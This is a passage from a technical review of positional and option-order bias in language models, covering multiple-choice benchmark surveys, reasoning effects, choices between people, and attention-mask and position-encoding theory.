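Across six benchmarks, the commercial models were more sensitive to the order of the options than to their letters in 17 of 18 comparisons, which seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues. The Llama 2 models had no consistent pattern. Llama-2-70B-Chat changed fewer answers when letter and position changed together than when either changed alone. That would happen if its letter and position preferences opposed each other, as Zheng and colleagues suggested for the version without chat training. The 13B model changed more answers when both changed, so its results don't support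 the same explanation.

The results on Winogrande, a test of which of two nouns belongs in a sentence, are unusually clear.

| Model | Letters reversed | Order reversed | Texts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 96.3% | 20.1% | 100.0% |

The 7B model almost always chose the same position, whatever its letter. The 13B model almost always chose the same letter, even when it moved, and the 70B model usually did too. All three scored below 50% on these two-option questions, so they apparently knew little about the answers and chose by position or letter instead. Even closely related models can differ in which of the two they favor on the same task.

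Wei and colleagues also counted the letters the models chose in the original prompts. On ARC, five of the six models chose C most often. Llama-2-13B-Chat chose A only 1.4% of the time, although A was correct on 22.6% of the questions. The 7B model, however, chose A 57.4% of the time and never chose D. Most models also leaned towards B or C on the other benchmarks. These counts could reflect a preference for the letters themselves or for the middle of the list.

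Even swapping two incorrect options can affect accuracy. In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024), researchers put every correct answer at D and then swapped only the first two options, along with their letters. The correct option kept its letter and place, but the models' answers still changed significantly. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy changed more than GPT-4's.

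### Newer models and longer lists

More recent experiments still give conflicting results on whether letter or position matters more. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) reports tests that changed the letters and the order separately, using a model trained to answer consistently across orderings. On JudgeBench, a test of judging between responses, the model was 79.0% consistent when only the letters changed and 45.5% consistent when only the order changed. On ARC, changing only the letters had little effect, and the model was 95.6% consistent.

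These figures may not apply to models without such training. On another judging benchmark, PreferenceBench, the trained model was 87.2% consistent when the options' letters and places changed together, as they had in training. Consistency was 62.8% when only the letters changed and 66.9% when only the order changed. The model had probably learned to handle ordinary reordering but remained less stable on prompts with unusual letter sequences.

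Position has a clearer effect in long lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 and 160 numbered options. One medical task had 160 options, and the correct one was equally likely to be anywhere in the list. Llama-3.1-8B chose from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time, and Qwen3-30B 46% of the time. The researchers then reversed the numbering, so that the first option had the highest number. The models still favored early options, which rules out a preference for low numbers as the main cause. The models answered with a number in both versions, so this test avoids the problem with removing labels.

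To study how an early option keeps its advantage, Lin and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of 80 options without the correct answer and noted which wrong option it rated highest. They then inserted the correct answer at different positions. The later it appeared, the more often the model stayed with that wrong option. The preference for early options grew with the length of the list, so it may be much weaker in a four-option question.

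### Is letter or place the main source?

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the measures. Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, while Zheng and colleagues used RStd, in which opposite preferences on different questions can cancel out.

This could explain the results for GPT-3.5, which both teams tested in slightly different versions. Its RStd on MMLU fell to 1.0 when the letters were removed, so it had almost no consistent preference for a position, at least when writing out its answer. But reversing the order of the options changed 31.0% of its answers, while reversing the letters changed 24.2%. The letters may therefore cause most of its overall bias, while position has a larger effect on individual answers.

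Ok and colleagues found that the skew tracks an estimated letter preference. This finding fits this explanation but isn't independent evidence for it, because the usual estimate comes from prompts with the letters in order and so includes any place preference too. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the estimate for their correction method PriDe, acknowledge this limitation.

The task may matter too, since the earlier résumé-ranking and legal-question examples gave opposite results. Given the Winogrande results, there may be no general answer even within one model family. A more direct test would shuffle the letters, have the model answer with a letter, and calculate RStd and the flip rate twice, once with the letters changing while the positions stay fixed and once the other way round.

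## Surveys of models by size, language and reasoning

Another way to study positional bias is to give many models the same questions and look for what the more biased ones have in common. Li and colleagues did this with eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion. They also included GPT-5.2, whose size OpenAI has not published.

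Li and colleagues had each model answer all of MMLU, about 14,000 questions, four times, first with every correct option at A, then at B and so on. They did this with each of four prompts. The models either gave a letter directly or reasoned first, after the instruction "Let's think step by step", in both cases with and without five solved examples. The table gives the placement range, which is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter, in percentage points.

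| Model | Direct | Direct, 5 examples | Step by step | Step by step, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

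### Model size

Li and colleagues conclude that increasing model size substantially reduces the bias, but the direct answers support this only weakly. When the prompt contains no examples, the smallest model has the widest range, but Qwen3-235B has the second widest, well above Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-V4 has more than twice as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3.2, and its range is five times as wide.

When the models answer directly without examples, larger models tend to have a somewhat narrower range. The rank correlation between size and range is −0.36 across the seven models of known size, which could easily be chance with so few models. Without Qwen3-1.7B, the correlation is 0.03. The results show that this very small model is strongly biased, but not that the bias keeps shrinking as models grow.

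With step-by-step prompting and no examples, the correlation is −0.85, which fits the claim much better. But the ranges under that prompt only vary from 1.5 to 5.1 points, so there is less variation for size to explain. Averaged over all four prompts, Qwen3-32B has the narrowest range, at 3.8 points, followed by GPT-5.2 at 4.4 and DeepSeek-V4 at 4.6.

The models also differ in more than size. Both DeepSeek models are among the three largest of known size, so any advantage of size could partly come from DeepSeek's training. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and have almost the same number of parameters, yet their ranges with five examples are 19.8 and 3.4 points. One difference is that Qwen3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Model families also differ in where they place the correct answer when they write multiple-choice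 questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* found that LLaMA models tend to put it at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C.

### Worked examples

Qwen3-1.7B had the largest accuracy range in the survey. Its accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct options moved from A to B, but only when the prompt included five examples with direct answers. The same examples also widened the range for Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2, and narrowed it for the other five models, in most cases slightly.

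Li and colleagues took the examples from an existing collection and suggest that its correct answers may be unevenly distributed across the letters. This is plausible, since the NonsenseQA experiment showed that models readily copy such patterns. If so, the 56.9 points reflect how strongly a small model imitates its prompt more than any lasting preference for A. A test with the same examples in several orders could separate the two effects.

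When the examples also included reasoning, seven of the eight models had ranges of 5.5 points or less. The exception was GPT-5.2, whose range was widest in English.

### Languages other than English

Li and colleagues also tested the models on translations of MMLU, using step-by-step prompting without examples.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
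| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The range is wider than in English in 30 of the 32 other cases, sometimes much wider. But for these languages Li and colleagues used a sample of 1,425 questions, a tenth of the English set, and small samples make a placement range look wider than it is.

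The range is the highest of the four accuracies minus the lowest, so it can't be negative. Even if a model has no positional bias, so that its true accuracy is the same at every letter, chance makes the measured accuracies differ slightly, which pushes the range above zero. If each accuracy has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected range is about $2.06\sigma$ for four letters, $1.13\sigma$ for two and $3.08\sigma$ for ten. The expected range grows with the number of letters because each one adds another chance of an extreme value.

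The size of $\sigma$ depends on the number of questions, $n$, and on the flip rate, $FL$, because only flipping questions can make accuracy differ between letters. If the model is right on those half the time, at random, then

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{FL \times 0.25}{n}}$$

With a flip rate of 20%, an unbiased model would have these expected ranges:

| Questions | $\sigma$ | Expected range |
|---|---|---|
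| 14,000 | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 1,425 | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 50 | 3.2 points | 6.5 points |

Noise could therefore account for much of DeepSeek-V4's range of 1.6 points in Spanish or Qwen3-235B's 1.3 in Arabic, but not for GPT-5.2's 20.8 in Chinese or Qwen3-32B's 29.5 in Arabic. Even if a model had a 50% chance of getting each question right, the expected range for 1,425 questions would be only 2.7 points.

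These two results also suggest that size alone does not remove the bias. GPT-5.2 has a wider range in Chinese than Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-32B has one of the narrowest ranges in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, but the widest of any model in Arabic. The bias seems to depend on the particular combination of model and language, perhaps because of how much of the training text was in that language. The scoring might also contribute, because it accepts an answer only if the letter matches exactly. If a model writes some letters in an unexpected form more often than others, its accuracy at those letters will look too low.

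DeepSeek-V4 is the best evidence for Li and colleagues' view, since its range was at most 3.4 points in all five languages. But it is only one model, and its range for direct answers in English was 8.1 points.

### Step-by-step answers and thinking models

The effect of step-by-step prompting is clearer than the effect of size, because Li and colleagues compared each model with and without it. When the prompt contained no examples, adding "Let's think step by step" narrowed the range for six of the eight models and left all eight at 5.1 points or less. The range for GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6 points, and the range for DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 1.6 to 3.4.

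Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that thinking models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, are nearly immune to positional bias. However, they tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in thinking mode. With thinking on, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied less across the answer letters. DeepSeek-V4 already had little bias without thinking, and its accuracy was lower with thinking on, which they think may come from overthinking simple questions. A model with similar accuracy across the letters may also still change its answer often when the options are reordered.

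TokenFeed's *The longer AI thinks the more it cheats* describes a May 2026 study with contrary results. Longer reasoning was associated with more positional bias in 12 of the 13 reasoning set-ups tested on MMLU, ARC and GPQA. The correlations were between 0.11 and 0.41 after controlling for accuracy. Models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain some of this association.

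The researchers therefore also cut the reasoning off at different points and had the model continue from there. NeuronFeed's *Research shows AI reasoning models develop stronger position bias* reports that later cuts led a 7-billion-parameter model to switch to the option in its preferred position more often, with the share rising from 16% to 32%. Difficulty is a somewhat less likely explanation for this increase. For the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, the bias score was only 0.019 overall but 0.071 for the longest quarter of its reasoning. An average over all questions, like the one Li and colleagues used, could easily miss such a bias.

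Two other studies found that reasoning increased positional bias in small models. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model answered questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, before and after two of the options were swapped. Its choice changed on 40–67% of the questions with thinking on, depending on the category, and on 18–27% with thinking off.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had four models choose between economic options, with and without an explanation first. The table gives the estimated positional bias. Zero means no bias, and the sign shows which position the model favors.

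| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.31 | −1.14 |

The bias became much stronger in three of the models, and in Qwen 3 it grew and changed direction. The researchers suggest the written reasoning may rationalize the choice of a position instead of correcting it.

Both studies used small models, but larger ones also show positional bias. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave models two versions of a machine learning paper, one of them with a planted flaw, and asked which was better. Models often chose the original in one order but not in the other. To test whether they had missed the flaw and simply picked a position, the researchers took the pairs where a model was right in only one order and had another model read its explanation in that order. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had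 identified the planted flaw in 92.0% of these cases, although it had one of the most visible position effects. So the order of the papers seems to have affected whether Opus found the flaw or how much weight it gave it. Order also changed how long the models reasoned and how confident they said they were.

Exam questions also provide indirect evidence. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.6% on ARC using written reasoning with the options in one order, and 88.4% when its reasoned answers from all rotations of the options were combined. Combining can change the score only on questions where the answers differ between rotations, so at least 4.8% of the questions had unstable answers. The same calculation gives at least 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4.1 mini. Some of these differences may be due to randomness in the written reasoning.

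Reasoning may help when it leads to a clearly better option, which would reconcile these results. Most MMLU questions have such an option, but many BBQ questions don't give enough information to decide between the people they describe, and a choice between two economic options may be a matter of taste. Li and colleagues' analysis of a related task fits this account. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 answer questions from 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and found 65 questions on which thinking improved its results. They attributed about two thirds of the improvements to comparing conflicting documents or picking out the relevant one.

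### Accuracy and uncertainty across 41 models

Ok and colleagues ran a larger survey of 41 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. They did not test every model on every benchmark, so the survey covers 446 model-benchmark pairs. They used first-token readout and asked each question with its answer options in every rotation.

Across these pairs, the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95, so more accurate models changed their answers much less often when the options were reordered. The correlation between accuracy and positional skew was only −0.33, so when an accurate model does change its answers, they may be skewed towards certain letters almost as strongly as a weaker model's.

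Part of the first correlation arises because a model's accuracy limits its flip rate. On two-option benchmarks, this limit alone would produce a correlation of about −0.76, and the observed value was −0.74, so those benchmarks give no evidence of a further link. The correlation was still −0.88 on four-option benchmarks where accuracy was too low for the limit to apply, and −0.89 when Ok and colleagues took each model's flip rate from one benchmark and its accuracy from others.

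Ok and colleagues also tested Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture that order matters most when a model is uncertain. For each question, they measured the gap in probability between the two most probable options in the original order. They then used the AUC to measure how well this gap separated flipping questions from stable ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipping question has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one. A value of 0.5 would mean that the gap is useless for telling them apart, and 1 that it separates them perfectly.

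| Comparison | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Flipping and stable questions | 0.85 |
| The same, most accurate third | 0.91 |
| The same, least accurate third | 0.78 |
| Flipping and stable questions with a wrong answer in every rotation | 0.76 |

Hard questions might have both small gaps and frequent flips, so the last row covers only questions the model got wrong every time. The gap still separated the flipping questions from the stable ones fairly well. Another concern is that the gap and one of the answers used to determine whether a question flipped both come from the original ordering. When Ok and colleagues left that answer out, the AUC fell only to 0.82 on benchmarks with at least three options.

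But uncertainty explains only part of the effect of option order. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) compared Gemma 4 12B with Qwen3-8B as the number of options grew from 2 to 20. The share of questions on which the leading option had a probability below 0.9 rose from 7% to 29% for Gemma and from 7% to 24% for Qwen. Gemma was therefore uncertain at least as often as Qwen, yet shuffling the options changed fewer of its answers.

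### Letter preference and the skew

Ok and colleagues also tested whether the changing answers matched each model's preference for particular letters. They estimated these preferences from 5% of a benchmark's questions and compared them with the answers to those questions in the other 95% whose answers changed. They measured the match by cosine, which is 1 when two patterns point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. For four-option benchmarks, the median cosine was 0.87, but it fell to −0.10 when they reassigned the estimated preferences to the wrong letters.

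They then changed the output scores. Dividing each letter's probability by the model's estimated preference for that letter reduced the skew by about 36% on average, but lowered the flip rate by only 2%. Dividing by preferences reassigned to the wrong letters raised the skew by about 34%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because each model is compared with itself, and it shows that the estimate captures something that affects the model's answers. It doesn't show where in the network the preference arises, or whether the preference is for the letter itself or its position.

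The survey's open models are mostly from 2024 and 2025. Ok and colleagues also tested the newer OpenAI models GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. Across the four rotations, Sol changed its answer on 3.6% of 535 MMLU questions and Terra on 11.6%, though much of this may be randomness. A cautious statistical test found no overall lean towards any letter in the three models, but did find one in nearly two fifths of the open-model pairs. Sol changed its answer on only about 19 questions, however, which is too few for the test to detect anything but a strong preference.

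### Choices between two people

Many practical decisions, unlike exam questions, have no right answer for an accurate model to choose. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people in cases such as a promotion, a mortgage application or a university place. Each prompt gave a name, a gender and a document for each person, and the model answered with a name.

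In 23,983 choices where being chosen was desirable, the models picked the person presented first 57.2% of the time. The position effect was slightly larger than the gender effect the experiment was designed to measure, as the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time. It was much weaker or absent when being chosen was undesirable, as with a layoff or an eviction.

Rozado found a stronger effect in an earlier experiment with job candidates' CVs. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favored the first. The exception, a reasoning model called Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, favored the second. So reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the bias here either, although a single model is weak evidence.

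Rozado's 2026 experiment repeated each choice with the genders swapped but kept the two documents in the same order, so a model might sometimes have chosen the first document because it was better. Such differences in quality should mostly even out over many pairs, but the design can't show which individual choices would have changed if the documents had been swapped. The models answered with names, so a preference for a letter can't explain the result.

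The difference between desirable and undesirable outcomes suggests that the bias is more than a fixed bonus for the first position. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found a related pattern in pairwise choices: models favored the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. A survey's average preferences may therefore depend heavily on which decisions it includes.

### What correlations across models can't show

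A model can flip less often even if the cause of its positional bias is just as strong, so the low flip rates of accurate models in these surveys don't show that the cause is gone. Suppose that two models answer two-option questions and both add 0.5 to the score of the letter A. This changes the choice only when the options' scores would otherwise be less than 0.5 apart. If that is true of 30% of the weaker model's questions but only 3% of the stronger model's, their flip rates will be 30% and 3%, even though their bias toward A is identical.

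Both models would also have the same skew, because every answer that flips would be an A. Ok and colleagues similarly found that accuracy was closely related to the flip rate and only loosely to the skew. The same account would explain why DeepSeek-R1 seemed almost unbiased overall but showed bias on the questions that took it longest. But the comparison of Gemma and Qwen shows that models can differ in their sensitivity to order as well as in their uncertainty, and a flip rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

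More accurate models also tend to be larger, newer and trained on more text, and any of these could affect both accuracy and bias. Ok and colleagues therefore don't claim that the link between uncertainty and flips is causal. Testing that would require changing a model's uncertainty without changing its preference for letters and positions, or the reverse, which isn't possible in a survey of already trained models.

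## Mathematical analysis of attention and position

Mathematical analysis of the design that nearly all current models share can show which positions in a text would influence the last token most, regardless of the words. The two parts of that design that depend on position are the causal mask, which hides later tokens, and the position encoding.

### The causal mask favors early tokens

Take a text of three tokens and a network in which every token spreads its attention equally over itself and all earlier tokens. Row $i$ of this matrix holds the weights that token $i$ gives to tokens 1 to 3:

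$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer, token 3's hidden state is an equal mixture of all three tokens. The second layer again mixes the three hidden states equally, but by now two of them are mixtures themselves. Token 1's state still comes entirely from token 1, while token 2's is half token 1 and token 3's is one third token 1. Token 1's share of the result is therefore

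$$\frac{1}{3} \times 1 + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{11}{18}$$

The same calculation gives 5/18 for token 2 and 2/18 for token 3. Token 1 gains because the later tokens pass on what they have already copied from it, even though token 3 never attends more to token 1 than to the others. After ten layers, token 1's share is 99.8%.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives an exact formula for this kind of network with any number of tokens and layers. Attention is also roughly equal before training, when the dot products of queries and keys average about zero. A bias towards early tokens could therefore exist before the model has learned anything.

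Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the same thing happens when attention is unequal. They analyzed a network with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward layers. Let $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ be token $j$'s share of token $i$'s mixture after layer $t$, counting layers from zero, so that $P^{(t)} = A^{(t)} \cdots A^{(0)}$. Wu and colleagues make two assumptions:

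- The matrices that produce the queries and keys stay below a fixed size in every layer.
- The matrices that transform the copied information also stay bounded when multiplied together across layers.

Then, for every token $i$,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} P^{(t)}_{i1} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,(1-(j-1)\varepsilon)^t \ \text{ for } j > 1$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. In words, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, and every other token's share shrinks at least exponentially.

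The result depends on the exponentials in the attention formula, which never give a weight of exactly zero. Every token therefore gives at least a small weight to token 1 in every layer. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so any share of the weight that reaches it stays there.

The mask affects where the influence ends up and how quickly it gets there. If each token can draw only on a few tokens just before it, influence still converges on the first token, but more slowly. If every token can draw on all of the first $K$ tokens, those $K$ tokens share the influence. This is one reason some proposed remedies redesign attention to ignore the order of the options.

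### Position encodings favor nearby tokens

Position encodings usually work against this bias. One of the simplest, ALiBi, subtracts $m(i-j)$ from the attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$, so each extra token of distance multiplies the weight by $e^{-m}$. In a single layer, this favors nearby tokens.

Over several layers, information can also travel from token $j$ to token $i$ through the tokens between them. Wu and colleagues show that the share of a token at distance $x = i - j$ is, up to constant factors,

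$$\binom{t+x}{x} e^{-mx}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the routes that cover this distance, and there are more of them when the distance is longer or the network is deeper. The exponential is the penalty for distance. Their product is largest near

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

If the penalty halves the weight at each step, then $e^m = 2$ and $x^* = t$. The greatest influence would come from roughly ten tokens back with about ten layers, and from roughly thirty tokens back with about thirty. The formula ignores constant factors, so it predicts this trend better than the exact location of the peak.

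Most current models instead use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates the queries and keys. For simplicity, Wu and colleagues' main analysis covers only the slowest rotation, since earlier research suggests that models rely mostly on slow ones. They find a similar trade-off, but the penalty is much weaker, at about $e^{-c(i-j)^2\theta^2}$, where $\theta$ is typically around 1/10,000 per token. Over 300 tokens, $(i-j)^2\theta^2$ is 0.0009. Unless $c$ is large, this rotation would hardly distinguish option A from option D in a short question, though faster rotations might.

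To test the theory, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on a matching task. Each sequence had eight labeled items followed by a query item, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched the query. During training, the match was equally likely to be at any position. Deeper networks still favored early items more than shallower ones did, with or without a position encoding. The two encodings, ALiBi and RoPE, both reduced this bias, and ALiBi reduced it more.

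In a second experiment, the match was always first or last during training. Two-layer networks with a position encoding learned to favor both ends, and their accuracy dipped in the middle. With the causal mask but no encoding, they learned to favor only the beginning. The architecture may therefore make some preferences easier to learn than others. The dip in the middle did not appear with any of the other training data, so it can't come from the architecture alone. MIT News reports that the work suggests a different mask, fewer attention layers, or more strategic use of position encodings could reduce the bias.

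### The part carried forward

Real models don't match Wu and colleagues' theorem, which predicts that the last token of a deep network will reflect almost nothing but the first token. One likely reason is that the theorem leaves out the residual connection, which adds each layer's attention output to the existing hidden state instead of replacing that state.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, include this connection by replacing each attention matrix with

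$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

The identity matrix $I$ leaves every token's state unchanged, and $\lambda_t$ is the share that comes from attention in layer $t$. Setting $\lambda_t = 1$ gives the earlier theory. In the three-token example with $\lambda_t = 1/2$, token 3 keeps half of its own state and draws the other half equally from all three tokens, so its weights on tokens 1, 2 and 3 in one layer are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The table shows how its final mixture depends on $\lambda_t$ and the number of layers.

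| Layers | Share from attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 50% | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| 32 | 5% | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

With two layers and half of each state carried forward, the weights form a U shape, and tokens in the middle have the least influence. The U shape disappears by the fourth layer, and at 32 layers, a common depth for a real model, the first token has nearly all the influence. If each layer takes only 5% of its state from attention, the U shape is still present at 32 layers.

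Herasimchyk and colleagues prove a general version of this under boundedness assumptions close to those of Wu and colleagues. If the sum of all the $\lambda_t$ stays finite as the network gets deeper, each token keeps some of its own influence. If the sum grows without limit, the first token takes over. No real network has infinitely many layers, but the bound behind the theorem also applies at finite depth:

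$$P_{ij} \le \exp\Big(-(j-1)\,\varepsilon \sum_t \lambda_t\Big)$$

Positional bias therefore depends on the total amount of mixing, which varies with both the number of layers and how much of each layer's output comes from attention.

They also prove that, at any finite depth, adding layers shifts influence towards early tokens, while carrying more of each state forward from one layer to the next, or using an encoding that favors nearby tokens, shifts it towards recent ones. These results require that, for any $k$, a later token never gives more total attention to the first $k$ tokens than an earlier token does. In the models with rotary encoding, this condition failed in about 0.42% of comparisons, and by tiny amounts.

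To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted the influence of each token in ten open models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They estimated $\lambda_t$ from how much attention contributed to the size of the hidden states at each layer. They measured actual influence as how strongly the probability of the predicted next token responded to small changes in each input token, averaged over many texts. They compared the predicted and measured profiles using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the mean distance was 0.62 for predictions from attention alone, 0.60 with half of each state carried forward and 0.09 with the estimated $\lambda_t$.

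The fit is close, but it doesn't show that the architecture alone produces the U shape, because the theory takes the $\lambda_t$ from trained models, along with the average attention patterns for models with rotary encoding. It explains how these quantities combine into a profile of influence, but not why training produced them. Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested the causal role of $\lambda_t$ by strengthening or weakening attention's contribution in six models. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons, which supports that role.

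### Layer-by-layer measurements

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured each position's influence inside GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B without modeling how it spreads. They moved a ten-word window along a text one word at a time and had the model predict the word after each window. Every word they analyzed appeared once at each of the ten positions, so differences between positions could not come from the words. At every layer, they used gradients to estimate how much the prediction depended on the hidden state at each position.

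The last two positions accounted for about 30–40% of the total in the early layers, compared with 20% if every position mattered equally. Their share rose with depth until nearly all of it was at the last word. The first two positions mattered more in the early layers, where they accounted for over 25% in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, than in later ones. Phi-2 had little bias toward the beginning at any depth.

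This is compatible with the theory, even though more layers favor early tokens in the theory, because the theory tracks which input token the information came from, while Rahimi and colleagues measured which hidden state held it at each layer. A model computes its prediction from the last token's final hidden state, so all the relevant information has to end up there, wherever it started. Even a model with no positional bias would show this concentration in the last layer.

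The early layers are a better comparison because less information has moved by then. Their small rise at the beginning and larger rise at the end roughly resemble the predicted U. The dip in the middle was also more pronounced in windows of 50 words.

The profiles barely changed from one text to another, even when Rahimi and colleagues shuffled all the words of a story (the correlations were above 0.99). Each profile is an average over hundreds of words, so the result shows only that the average pattern doesn't depend on what the text means. Meaning could still matter more than position in any one prompt.

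### A passage before or after the options

The causal mask also limits what information the model's representations of the options can contain. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested this on reading-comprehension questions by placing the passage either before or after the question and options. Across four benchmarks and 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, a gap of 14.7 points.

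With the passage last, the options' hidden states can't contain anything from it, because they depend only on earlier tokens. In information-theoretic terms,

$$I(h_O; C \mid Q, O) = 0$$

where $h_O$ is the options' hidden states, $C$ the passage, $Q$ the question and $O$ the options. Once the question and options are known, the states carry no information about the passage. The last token of the prompt can still draw on everything, but it has to compare the passage with options that the model processed without it.

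Models might also do worse with the passage at the end because they have seen fewer such prompts. Ok and Lee compared nine models with versions trained to follow instructions, which they expected to have seen more passage-first prompts. The average accuracy gaps between the two orders were almost the same, at 14.7 and 14.1 points. Five solved examples with the passage last raised accuracy in that order by only 3.1 points on average, though two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-2-2B, gained 11.1 and 8.8 points. These tests make unfamiliarity an unlikely main cause but don't rule it out, since ordinary text might also tend to put a passage before questions about it.

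Ok and Lee found evidence against another possible explanation, that a long passage makes the model forget the options before it. When they asked models to repeat the options word for word, the models succeeded 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

Comparisons with other architectures are more direct evidence that the mask matters. The gap was 2.3 points for Flan-T5 models, whose prompt tokens can attend to both earlier and later ones. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that also lets tokens attend to later ones, scored 77–80% in both orders. FalconMamba has no attention but reads strictly from left to right, and its gap was over 18 points. The likely cause is therefore left-to-right processing in general, of which the causal mask is one form. Ok and Lee also cite BERT and similar models, which had almost no gap, but these scored below the 25% expected from guessing,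 so their results are weak evidence either way.

Ok and Lee then changed what the options could draw on.

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, options blocked from drawing on it | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, options' states copied from the passage-first prompt | 60.5% |
| Passage last, options repeated after it | 62.8% |

Blocking the options from using the passage reduced accuracy far below the passage-last score, so it probably disrupted more than their access to the passage. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 97.8% to 24.5%, although it scored over 93% with the passage last. Copying the states had mixed results, from a gain of 16.6 points for Qwen3-4B to a loss of 5.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Repeating the options is the most convincing of these tests, because it leaves the network unchanged and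 raised the average accuracy of all 21 models.

Step-by-step reasoning also gives a model more chances to compare the options with the passage. It reduced the average gap to 7.5 points across the 21 models, and from 11.8 to 2.0 points in Gemini 3 Flash. Without reasoning, Gemini scored 75.5% with the passage last and 66.4% with no passage, so it still made some use of the passage even though the options came first and could not attend to it. Ok and Lee report that the smaller models scored barely higher with the passage last than without it.

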